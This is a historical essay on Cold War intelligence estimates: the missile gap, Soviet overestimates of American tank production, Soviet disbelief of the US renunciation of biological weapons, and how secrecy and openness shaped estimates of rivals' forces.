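Soviet leaders added claims of their own. In December 1958 a Soviet delegate in Geneva announced that ICBMs were in mass production, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, repeated the claim in February 1959. That November he told journalists that one factory had turned out 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. But the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM, was having problems. It was huge and needed very cold liquid fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long, so each launch site required a lot of equipment. The Soviet Union fired no ICBMs from Tyuratam between 29 May 1958 and 17 February 1959, when the boasts became most insistent.

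Khrushchev's son later recalled asking his father why he exaggerated. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles was not so important, and that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power". Eisenhower was not impressed when asked about a Soviet minister's claim that the missiles could hit any point precisely, and recalled that the Soviets also said they had "invented the flying machine and the automobile".

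Trained analysts were easier to fool than the president. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts whose classified study of the episode Bird and Bird also reprint, describe a June 1959 paper assessing Khrushchev's statements, in which the CIA accepted as fact that the Soviet Union had begun mass production. The bluff probably worked because it agreed with what the agency already expected. The CIA had forecast hundreds of missiles before the loudest boasts began, so the claims made an existing estimate harder to abandon.

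The CIA and the Air Force drew opposite conclusions from the pause in Soviet missile testing. The CIA correctly reasoned that the Soviet Union was having difficulties, while the Air Force assumed that testing had stopped because the missile was ready to deploy.

A similar argument took place in private in August 1958. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former secretary of the Air Force, brought Thomas Lanphier to see the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile, and believed that the Soviet Union had tested many more ICBMs than the six the CIA had counted. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests, so he reasoned that a country about to deploy 100 of them, as forecast, must have carried out more than six. An investigation found no extra tests, and the investigators suspected that Lanphier's sources had been counting shorter-range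 missiles. Lanphier was right that the forecast and the test count conflicted. He concluded that the CIA was missing tests, while Dulles and the CIA's analysts slowly came to believe that the forecast was wrong.

### From possible to probable figures

Until 1960, American officials gave Congress figures for what the Soviet Union could build. In January 1960 the new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told a House committee that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability", and that the latest estimate was the first to show what the Soviet Union probably would do. Evidence from missile tests supported the change. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the middle of 1959, but it had carried out 25. The panel inferred that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the intelligence agencies stopped believing it was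 a crash effort.

The correction was right, but it looked like a trick. A week after Gates spoke, Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by announcing that members wanted to know "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles repeatedly explained that the new estimate reflected not only a new yardstick but also new information about Soviet decisions. But the senators had heard a large number the year before, and now, in an election year, an administration that wanted to hold down military spending was giving them a smaller one.

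The new figures were still much too high, as the table shows. The last column gives the counts Parkinson and Potter report from the CIA's later analysis of the whole programme.

| Estimate issued | Soviet ICBM force projected | Launchers that existed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | 500 missiles by the end of 1962, or the end of 1961 in a crash programme | 38 in mid-1962, 91 in mid-1963 |
| August 1958 | 100 missiles during 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 | 4 in mid-1960, 38 in mid-1962 |
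| February 1960 (NIE 11-8-59) | 35 on launchers by mid-1960, 140–200 by mid-1961, 350–450 by mid-1963 (Air Force: 640) | 4, then 4, then 91 |
| August 1960 (NIE 11-8-60) | By mid-1961, about 50 (Army and Navy) or 200 (Air Force). By mid-1963, 200 (Army and Navy), 400 (CIA) or 700 (Air Force) | 4, then 91 |
| June 1961 (NIE 11-8-61) | For mid-1961, "a few" (Army and Navy), 50–100 (majority) or at least 120 (Air Force) | 4 |
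| September 1961 (NIE 11-8/1-61) | 10–25 launchers already in place | 4 in mid-1961 |

The February 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961 but only four or five times too high for 1963, so part of the error was in timing. The Soviet Union did build a large missile force, but later than the agencies expected and with better missiles than the SS-6. Parkinson and Potter identify the main flaw as ignorance of the Soviet decision to deploy very few SS-6s. Analysts had seen the Soviet Union continue testing the missile and reasonably assumed that it planned to deploy it. Moving from possible to probable figures could not correct that assumption.

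By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a single forecast, and they attached 36 dissenting footnotes to the estimate. The Air Force, which would gain most from a large Soviet missile force, gave the highest figures. The Army and the Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest. According to Kaplan, few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low figures seriously, partly because the Army and Navy's motive seemed so plain. The low figures were the nearest to the truth, but even they allowed for about 50 missiles in mid-1961, when the Soviet Union had four launchers. Service interests can explain why the forecasts differed, but they less easily explain why even the services that wanted a small number overestimated.

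Sources differ partly because they count different things. The February 1960 estimate allowed for 50 Soviet missiles by the middle of that year but only 35 on launchers, and a missile without a launcher is of no immediate use. The Arms Control Association counts two deployed Soviet ICBMs at the end of 1960, while Parkinson and Potter count four launchers, most likely because some tallies include test-range pads that the Soviet Union could have used in a war. Sources also differ on the 1957 forecasts. According to the Association, the Air Force forecast 500 missiles for 1960, while Kaplan says the agencies together forecast 500 for the end of 1962. The August 1958 estimate, which predicted 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 a year or two later, fits Kaplan's dates better. None of these differences implies that the missile gap existed. The United States had its first operational Atlas in September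 1959, and the Association finds that it never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the period of the scare.

Journalists published even higher figures. In October 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop, citing secret intelligence, wrote that the Soviet Union would have 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. That was more than twice the highest figure for 1963 in any of the estimates in the table. Bird and Bird list selective leaks among the pressures on the government, along with politicians and the press exaggerating Soviet statements. Readers of such a column saw the number but not the dissents, and could not check its source.

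### Proving a negative

Analysts had to show that the Soviet Union had not deployed hundreds of missiles, but the missiles could always have been in places they had not yet searched. Bird and Bird call this the real problem for American intelligence and think only coverage of every possible site could have solved it.

Analysts narrowed the search by asking what a missile force would need. The SS-6 was so heavy that the Soviet Union could move it only by rail, and U-2 photographs showed tracks running right up to the launch pad at Tyuratam. Pilots could therefore search along the railways. CIA analysts also asked American contractors what the United States had needed to deploy its own missiles. By analogy, a Soviet force of 500 missiles might have required as many as 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and the analysts found no sign of activity on that scale. Such mirror-imaging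 often misled people in these years, but here it gave the analysts a sound reason to doubt that the force existed.

In the spring of 1960, an interagency working group reviewed about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have deployed ICBMs. The Air Force supplied its own closely held list of suspected sites only after the group demanded it. The group confirmed one site, the test range at Tyuratam. It classed none as probable and four as possible, left 12 undetermined, and rated the rest doubtful or negative. A U-2 flight that February had found no missile sites. The Air Force kept insisting that the Soviet Union had deployed as many as 100 missiles, while the Army, the Navy and the CIA doubted that it had deployed any.

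Intelligence officers in the Strategic Air Command went further than the rest of the Air Force. They gave briefings, with charts and photographs, on missiles they believed the Soviet Union was hiding in barn silos, medieval monasteries and unexplained buildings in remote areas. If the missiles were hidden this way, photographs that showed none were not evidence against a large Soviet force.

U-2 photographs helped show that there was no bomber gap, but they did not settle whether there was a missile gap, although the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission* credits them with helping to disprove both. The 24 flights over the Soviet Union covered the two main test ranges well but did not cover most of the possible deployment areas. Bird and Bird conclude that the photographs never answered the crucial question of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had deployed. Francis Gary Powers's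 flight on 1 May 1960 might have helped most, because its planned route included the suspected bases at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Soviet forces shot him down, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, took over the search. After a long run of failures, the programme recovered its first film from space in August 1960. That mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. The pictures were much less sharp, but the satellite could cover the wide areas between the railways that U-2s had never reached. A second successful mission that December photographed an ICBM site for the first time. As coverage grew during 1961, analysts could rule out suspected sites that turned out not to be missile bases or to be only in the early stages of construction.

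Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, made contact with the CIA and the British in 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. A report of 16 May records his view that the missile gap was a hoax, and that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge programme that hardly existed. Penkovsky also warned that the Soviet Union would have many missiles in time. A single spy might be mistaken or planted, and the CIA did not consider his testimony conclusive. But it made it much more plausible that analysts had found so little in photographs because there was little to find. The discovery that the Soviet Union was already testing two newer missiles also supported this explanation, since it would have had less reason to deploy many SS-6s.

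In June 1961 the agencies still could not tell whether they lacked evidence because their coverage was poor and Soviet security was good, or because the Soviet Union had deployed few missiles. In early September, after satellite photographs had identified two ICBM complexes, a panel of experts concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 operational launch pads. On 21 September 1961 the agencies estimated the force at 10 to 25 launchers and expected little growth in the following months. The Air Force still dissented, arguing that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap.

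### Eisenhower's secret evidence

Soviet secrecy made the Soviet Union look stronger, but it explains only part of this history, because the United States also kept its own evidence secret. Eisenhower had U-2 photographs that undercut the bomber gap and would not publish them. When the CIA cut its estimates of Soviet Bison bombers in November 1956, members of Congress who had never heard of the U-2 suspected that either the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more money or the White House had lowered the new ones to spend less. Officials who knew the reason for the change could not reveal it. In January 1960, Dulles, Gates and the Air Force's chief of staff each gave the Senate a different number of Soviet missiles. Dulles's number drew on the overflights, but he could not tell the senators that.

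Secrecy also misled experts who worked for the government. In 1959 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the Air Force funded. RAND's strategists then saw only the Air Force's figures, or the even higher ones from the Strategic Air Command. They tested their conclusions against Soviet attacks with 150 or 250 missiles and thought they were being cautious, not knowing that other agencies expected about 50.

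The Soviet government knew about the flights despite this secrecy. It detected the U-2 from the start and protested within days of the first flights over its territory. Eisenhower had other reasons for silence. He told aides that Soviet protests were one thing, but that any "loss of confidence by our own people" would be quite another. An admission would have confirmed that the United States was violating international law. It might also have provoked the Soviet Union during the Berlin crisis and wrecked a summit at which Eisenhower's main asset was a reputation for honesty. For the same reasons he kept refusing to authorise more flights, and none crossed the Soviet Union in the 16 months before July 1959. In February 1959, officials argued that only photographs would convince Symington and other critics, but Eisenhower preferred to wait for the satellites.

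Eisenhower's evidence was weaker for missiles than for bombers. U-2 pilots had found no Soviet missile bases outside the test range, but they had not looked at most of the country. According to Kaplan, the president's confidence came in good part from the earlier bomber scare. Eisenhower had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out why the predicted bombers never appeared. Goodpaster reported that the old estimates had relied on false assumptions about production and on a second factory that the Soviet Union never built. After that, Eisenhower felt able to resist the missile forecast. He was right to do so, but he could not have proved it to a sceptical senator even by publishing every photograph.

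### What Kennedy knew

John F. Kennedy spoke of a "missile gap" as early as August 1958 and made it a theme of the 1960 presidential campaign. In July 1960 Eisenhower arranged for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Strategic Air Command and Dulles to brief Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, and Kennedy kept using the phrase. That October he said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in these "very decisive weapons" in the early 1960s.

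The dates of the intelligence estimates suggest that Kennedy presented an uncertain forecast as settled, though some historians conclude that he knowingly used a false missile gap. When the briefings took place, the current estimate was that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961, more than the 65 that the United States had planned. No satellite had yet returned a photograph, and the revised estimate that came out on 1 August contained 36 dissents. Dulles could have told Kennedy that the forecasts were falling and that the agencies disagreed, but not that the gap did not exist. The Arms Control Association says that Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend, but also notes that the intelligence agencies had given him estimates that they later lowered. It quotes a study which found that Kennedy "chose to believe the Air Force numbers" over what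 administration officials told Congress. He picked the highest of several forecasts, which helped his campaign whether or not he believed it.

Once in office, the Kennedy administration backed away from the claim. In February 1961 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that if there was one it favoured the United States. The intelligence agencies reached the same conclusion seven months later. In the spring of 1963 Kennedy was still trying to find out what had happened, and he asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a history of the missile gap.

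## Did American openness give Soviet leaders an accurate picture of the United States?

While American analysts were searching railway lines for missiles that the Soviet Union had not built, Soviet analysts could read the American defence budget, the record of congressional hearings and newspaper stories about failed rocket launches. Yet in several cases that historians can now check, this access did not give Soviet leaders a much better understanding of the United States than American leaders had of the Soviet Union. Soviet officials badly overestimated American industry, and many of them disbelieved, or chose to ignore, a true announcement that the United States had given up biological weapons.

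### Good spies and few analysts

*Soviet leaders and intelligence* (Garthoff, 2015) describes Soviet intelligence services as good at espionage but mediocre at interpreting what they found. It concludes that Soviet leaders followed their own views and party ideology more often than their intelligence. Raymond Garthoff had worked for the CIA and the RAND Corporation before becoming an American diplomat.

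According to a review of the book in The Washington Times (2015), the CIA had about one analyst for every operations officer, while the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, had about one analyst for every ten operations officers in the 1970s and 1980s. KGB officers in New York got the names and posts of United Nations diplomats wrong and cited American Communist Party sources as authorities on American politics. Analysts in Moscow felt free to disregard such reports. But the intelligence services generally told the leadership what it wanted to hear, and much of their reporting falsely claimed that the Pentagon was planning war against the Soviet Union.

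The KGB also misled itself. It forged passages in American documents to turn other countries against the United States. Some of its officers then sent Moscow information from contacts who had been fed the disinformation by the KGB.

Finel and Lord argue that observers misread an open society because it produces too many conflicting statements. Garthoff puts more of the blame on the observer. The KGB had too few people to sort through the statements, and leaders who already felt sure what the Americans wanted had little use for the analysis. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev told intelligence chiefs that the leadership needed "to know the truth in order to make correct decisions", but Garthoff finds that even he came to ignore reports he did not like.

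### The 75,000 tanks

In one of Garthoff's examples, the GRU, the Soviet military's intelligence service, reported that the United States was producing 75,000 tanks a year, when the real number was about 500. The Soviet military used the higher figure to justify keeping and modernising its own huge stock of tanks.

It is hard to see how anyone could have believed this figure was current production. American factories built 28,497 tanks in 1943, their best year of the Second World War, and Congress debated peacetime purchases in public. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of mobilisation capacity, meaning what American industry could produce after switching to war work.

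Vitaly Shlykov, a former GRU officer who became a senior Russian defence official in the early 1990s, describes reports of that kind in *Back into the Future, Or Cold War Lessons for Russia* (2006). He writes that Soviet commanders did not believe they had military superiority and assumed that in a war the West would quickly make up for its shortage of weapons by mobilising its factories. The GRU regularly reported that the United States and its allies had huge resources for doing this, and Shlykov calls these supposed resources "a decisive factor" in the constant growth of Soviet arms production. He does not mention the figure of 75,000 there, so the connection is an inference, though a likely one.

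If this is right, Soviet planners made much the same mistake as the Americans who believed in the missile gap, because they justified their real tank production by what American factories might produce at full effort. American openness did not prevent the mistake, because the planners were preparing for a long war and the published budget showed only what the United States was buying in peacetime.

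Soviet leaders had some reason to worry about American factories. The United States built 331 tanks in 1940, 4,052 in 1941 and 24,997 in 1942, according to Shlykov's *И танки наши быстры* ("And Our Tanks Are Swift"), published in a Soviet journal in 1988. But an estimate of 75,000 tanks a year was still more than two and a half times the wartime peak.

Soviet officials had made similar errors before the war. They estimated that Britain could build 30,000 tanks a year and France 18,000. Britain built 32 tanks in 1937 and 1,399 in 1940, when it was urgently replacing those it had lost at Dunkirk. Even in 1942, its best wartime year and a fairer test of capacity, it built 8,611, less than a third of the Soviet estimate. Shlykov thought the error was too large for simple ignorance and that the Soviet command had probably refused to see the truth.

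In the mid-1980s, Shlykov had also set up a group within the GRU, at its leadership's request, to assess NATO's military and economic strength. According to Pankin (2011) in The Moscow Times, the group found that the General Staff, which planned Soviet military strategy, had vastly overestimated the threat. It also found that officers had a selfish motive, since they gained promotions and perks when the country built more tanks. If so, the estimate served to justify tanks that officers already wanted.

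Shlykov's 1988 article offers a less cynical explanation. Shlykov estimated that the Soviet army lost more than 20,000 tanks a year at the height of the war with Germany, and many people came out of the war feeling that the country could never have enough. Much of this evidence comes from Shlykov, who disliked the policy, but the production figures support the claim that the threat was exaggerated. The Pentagon counted 17,350 Soviet tanks built between 1974 and 1982, compared with 6,400 American tanks, or roughly 700 American tanks a year.

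The estimates also affected the civilian economy. Planners built oil refineries to fuel tens of thousands of tanks and aircraft in wartime, and the refineries produced more fuel than the country could use in peacetime.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Over the next few years, the government destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign reporters and began converting its laboratories to cancer research. Few governments have given a rival such public evidence that they were abandoning a weapon.

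At the end of 1971, by contrast, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The programme became illegal when the treaty took effect in 1975. It eventually had between 40 and 50 facilities, some of which could have started producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

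Soviet officials said they did not believe the Americans. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to the former American weapons laboratories and complained of its "superficiality". The best evidence of what Soviet scientists heard comes from interviews that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas carried out with them, described in Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). The scientists had all attended KGB briefings where officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to as well. Some thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism.

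Zilinskas believes that the heads of the KGB and the GRU must have known that the American programme had ended, because they saw the raw intelligence. They may not have told their subordinates or the civilian officials who made decisions. "Soviet disbelief" may therefore have been sincere among some military planners, while their superiors may have found it useful to claim that the programme continued. The claim was also hard to disprove, because anyone making it could admit that the American laboratories had closed and say that the work had moved to universities and private companies.

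Soviet observers who distrusted the president's announcement could find support for their distrust in other American publications. In 1970 a US Army journal for senior officers ran a lead article called "Ethnic Weapons", about weapons that would harm only people of certain races. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the authorities approved of the idea, and Zilinskas suggests that Soviet officers read it that way, a case of mirror-imaging. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an American magazine, that the United States had long been working on "genetic weapons", based partly on Pentagon budget documents from 1963 and 1970. Their article appeared too late to influence the decision of 1971, but it shows how public records could be used to support such distrust.

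### The American deception

The United States also lied to the Soviet Union about its biological weapons programme. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological weapons research. For about a year and a half after Nixon truthfully announced the end of the biological programme, they used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that it was secretly continuing. Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general secretly working for the Americans, was among the agents who passed on such falsehoods. The National Security Council, which advises the president, and the CIA learned of the messages only in early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year.

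A planted report can undo the effect of a true announcement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Soviet analyst starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a secret American programme. The analyst expects a government that had really stopped its programme to announce this and invite reporters 90% of the time, and a cheating government to do the same 30% of the time. After the announcement, the odds of a secret programme fall from 1:1 to 1:3 (0.3/0.9), a probability of 25%.

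A trusted agent then reports that a secret programme exists. If the analyst thinks such a report is six times as likely when there is a programme as when there is not, the odds of a programme rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The false report has more than outweighed the true announcement. The experiments in which people gave secret documents more weight than public ones suggest that a real official might trust the agent's report even more.

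Discovering the trick would only partly undo the damage. The analyst would ignore the agent's report, but might also decide that a government willing to plant reports would stage a renunciation. If the analyst now thinks a cheating government would do so 60% of the time instead of 30%, the announcement lowers the probability of a secret programme only to 40%.

### Did disbelief cause the Soviet programme?

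Leitenberg concludes that the false messages did not affect the Central Committee's decision to approve the expansion, although the approval came only months after the messages stopped. He interviewed former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior scientists from the programme, and examined Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, which never mention the American messages. Soviet intelligence never found any site in the United States where the supposed secret work was going on.

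The documents are weak evidence on this point because officials wrote them at least 14 years after the decision. The Soviet records of the decision itself remain secret, so the case against the deception depends mainly on the interviews.

Other motives for the programme are easier to document. The Soviet Union had started work on biological weapons in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had such a programme. By 1970 its scientists were also far behind in genetics. Joseph Stalin and Nikita Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, and biologists could not teach or practise it openly until Khrushchev lost power in 1964.

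Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named him as the person who did most to win political support for the new programme. Soviet commanders also habitually copied new American technology, and were building up forces along the Chinese border after fighting there in 1969.

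Disbelief could have mattered most in an argument inside the defence ministry. Some officials there thought biological weapons were pointless for a country with so many nuclear ones. Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case, since the Americans had concluded that the weapons had little military use. Zilinskas thinks that General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet programme, probably told these sceptics that the United States had lied and had moved its work elsewhere. On this reading, Smirnov and Ovchinnikov wanted the programme for their own reasons, and distrust of the Americans helped them get it without being the main cause. Zilinskas has to infer much of this.

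Soviet scientists did believe American publications about how to make biological weapons. After 1945 they learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American wartime programme, who stressed spreading germs through the air. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of research in the expanded Soviet programme followed something already visible in the American one. Soviet designers apparently also copied small biological bombs that the Pentagon had described in public reports. Soviet scientists could test a published design in their own laboratories, but they had no comparable way to check a claim that a programme had ended, so its value to them depended on whether they trusted the people making it.

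### Watching for a surprise attack

In 1981 the KGB and the GRU began an operation called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Their officers in Western capitals had to look for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing to strike first, such as lights burning late in government offices.

Garthoff found that when Soviet intelligence officers reported no real signs of an attack, their chiefs urged them to "redouble efforts to find evidence that was not there". By Yoder and Spaniel's reasoning, years of finding nothing in countries with a free press should have calmed Moscow instead.

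Historians disagree about how frightened the leaders themselves were. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, described a crisis in 1983 in which Moscow feared an attack. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, deputy head of the General Staff at the time, called that account a self-serving falsification in a February 1991 interview with John Hines. The interview appears in OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, a record that the Pentagon commissioned. According to Hines's notes, "War was not considered imminent." Akhromeev argued that Gordievsky could not have known what the military thought, because the KGB and the General Staff shared few secrets.

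Both witnesses had reasons to slant their accounts. A defector gains from having an important story, and a marshal would not want to admit that his staff had panicked. Akhromeev's denial also covers only the military. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had run the KGB when RYaN began, and the General Staff may not have known everything he feared.

The disagreement is partly about how soon Soviet officials expected an attack. A 1995 study by the contractor BDM drew on interviews with former Soviet officers, military analysts and industrial specialists. According to History News Network's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, virtually all said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. Some of their evidence was accurate. Soviet satellites showed that American missile silos were relatively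 poorly protected and close together. Missiles that could not survive an attack would be useful mainly to a country that fired first, so the high command took them for first-strike weapons.

The Soviet military could therefore have feared American plans for years without expecting an attack in any particular week. Akhromeev's interview fits that view. He told Hines that each side had made "a tremendous misreading" of the other's intentions, and that he had been very distrustful of the Americans until 1988. That year he met the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and was reassured that they were thoughtful and responsible. Akhromeev had had access to American budgets, hearings and newspapers throughout his two decades on the General Staff.

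## Does secrecy usually make a rival look stronger than it is?

The bomber gap, the missile gap and the Soviet belief in 75,000 American tanks a year were all overestimates. They are a poor guide to how secrecy usually affects an estimate, because people remember them partly for being so wrong. American intelligence also missed or underrated several secret programmes, and in the 1950s it overrated some Soviet forces while underrating others.

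### The German atomic bomb

Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. German chemists had split the uranium atom in 1938, and some of the world's best physicists still worked in Germany, but wartime secrecy hid what they were doing. In June 1942 Adolf Hitler decided against an all-out effort, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recount in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). Hitler's armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The United States went ahead with its own bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of the country's gross domestic product in 1944. Allied investigators did not learn how little Germany had achieved until late 1944, from papers they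 captured in Strasbourg.

The Allies lacked evidence that Germany had decided not to build giant bomb factories, because a decision not to do something leaves little for a spy to find. They saw no such factories, but Germany could have hidden them well.

Belfield and Ruhl call the Manhattan Project a mistaken sprint, a crash programme against a rival who was not racing, and they describe the American missile build-up the same way. They argue that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner and gave Soviet spies something to steal. They think governments could make the same mistake with AI, and cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that a state can easily fake progress in AI and lead others to pursue capabilities that nobody has.

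The German case is weaker evidence of a biased estimate than it first appears. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to start in 1942, given how little they knew. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so dangerous that even a modest chance of one justified the effort, so the sprint could turn out unnecessary without anyone having estimated badly. Work also continued after the Strasbourg papers showed that there was no German bomb, so fear of Germany can't have been the only reason for the project.

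### Programmes that outsiders missed

In the summer of 1949, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American analysts had misjudged how quickly it could obtain enough uranium. They also did not know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb.

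The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. Western governments suspected that it was breaking the 1972 treaty, particularly after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. They learned how large it was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. By then it had been growing for well over a decade. Much of the work took place in institutes that claimed to do civilian research, and satellites could not photograph what went on inside their laboratories.

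Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and American analysts generally expected it to need until the late 1990s to build a bomb. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, conclude that Iraq had come very close to having one before the war. Inspectors later found that it had been enriching uranium with electromagnetic separators, a method the United States had given up after the Second World War, while analysts had been watching for purchases of more modern equipment.

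Iraq kept hiding parts of its nuclear programme, and most of its biological weapons programme, for years after the war. Coe and Vaynman point out that outsiders discovered what it was hiding only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

### Iraq in 2003

American intelligence agencies judged in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, although it planned to start again once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman write that the 2002 judgement rested "almost entirely on presumption". Iraq had been so good at hiding things that analysts did not expect to find direct evidence and were not worried by its absence.

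Iraq had also obstructed the most intrusive inspections, which made it look guilty. Coe and Vaynman argue that the regime obstructed them because it feared inspectors would learn things that would help the United States, which was trying to organise Saddam's overthrow.

Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors was strong evidence of hidden weapons only if an innocent Iraq would have been unlikely to obstruct them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 50% estimate that Iraq has hidden weapons, and that a government hiding weapons would obstruct inspectors 95% of the time. If the analyst thinks an innocent government would obstruct them only 10% of the time, the odds of hidden weapons rise to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%. If the analyst realises that an innocent government afraid of a coup would obstruct them 80% of the time, the odds rise only to about 1.2 to 1, or 54%.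 The analysts of 2002 saw the obstruction but did not have a good understanding of what Saddam feared.

### Too high and too low in the same years

Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares American forecasts of Soviet forces with what the Soviet Union built. In the mid-1950s, American agencies projected that it would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, which could reach the United States. It never had more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers. The agencies also expected the number of jet medium bombers, which were suited to targets in Europe and Asia, to level off at about 700, but by 1960 there were more than twice as many.

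The agencies repeated the pattern with missiles. They forecast hundreds of intercontinental missiles that did not appear. At the same time, they expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it deployed 709.

Soviet secrecy was the same for both kinds of weapon, so it can't explain why one set of forecasts was too high and the other too low. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross the ocean and assumed that Soviet planners did too. But Soviet planners were also worried about the American and allied forces stationed around their borders.

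Estimates of Soviet manpower were too low at times and too high at others because they hardly changed. Throughout the early and middle 1950s, the agencies gave figures between 4 and 4.5 million. The actual number was below 4 million in 1948, peaked at almost 6 million around 1952–53 and was back near 4 million by the late 1950s.

In January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men, about 700,000 fewer than the American estimate. CIA director Allen Dulles ordered a new study. The CIA pressed the military services to justify their figures in detail, and in many cases they couldn't. The agencies then agreed that Khrushchev's number was "substantially correct". He was wildly exaggerating his missile force at the time, so an observer who assumed that every Soviet claim was too high would have underestimated the number of soldiers.

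### Missiles in plain sight

After the missile gap collapsed, American forecasts of Soviet intercontinental missiles became too low. The figures below come from Garthoff.

| Forecast issued | Soviet launchers projected | Launchers that existed |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 (Air Force: 600–900) | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
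| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even the Air Force, which had given the highest figures during the missile gap, made a forecast in 1964 that was too low. Later forecasts rose but remained too low until 1970, when the agencies offered three projections ranging from 1,350 to 2,100. Garthoff calls that range too broad to be of much use.

Analysts made these errors because they did not know how many more launchers Soviet leaders intended to build. Satellites were photographing Soviet silos, and their estimates of existing launchers were accurate. In March 1963, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* reported no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to "outstrip or even match the US" in intercontinental weapons. For several years, analysts assumed that Moscow would build only enough missiles to deter an attack.

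Analysts struggled for most of the 1960s to find criteria for interpreting the growing Soviet force, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*. Garthoff finds it hard to understand why they were so slow to consider that Soviet leaders might want to equal the United States. The Americans also said they wanted only deterrence while they were building more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. In this case, mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do, would have given a better forecast.

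### Wohlstetter's charge and Team B

Officials in the Johnson administration had begun to doubt the estimates by the mid-1960s, according to the Wilson Center. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, publicly accused the CIA in the magazine *Foreign Policy* of systematically underestimating Soviet missile deployment. He was attacking a popular theory that American overestimates drove the arms race.

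The table supports Wohlstetter on the 1960s. But he used forecasts made after the missile gap, and the forecasts from 1957 to 1961 were too high. He showed that the agencies' forecasts were too low for a decade, but not that the agencies are inherently prone to underestimate.

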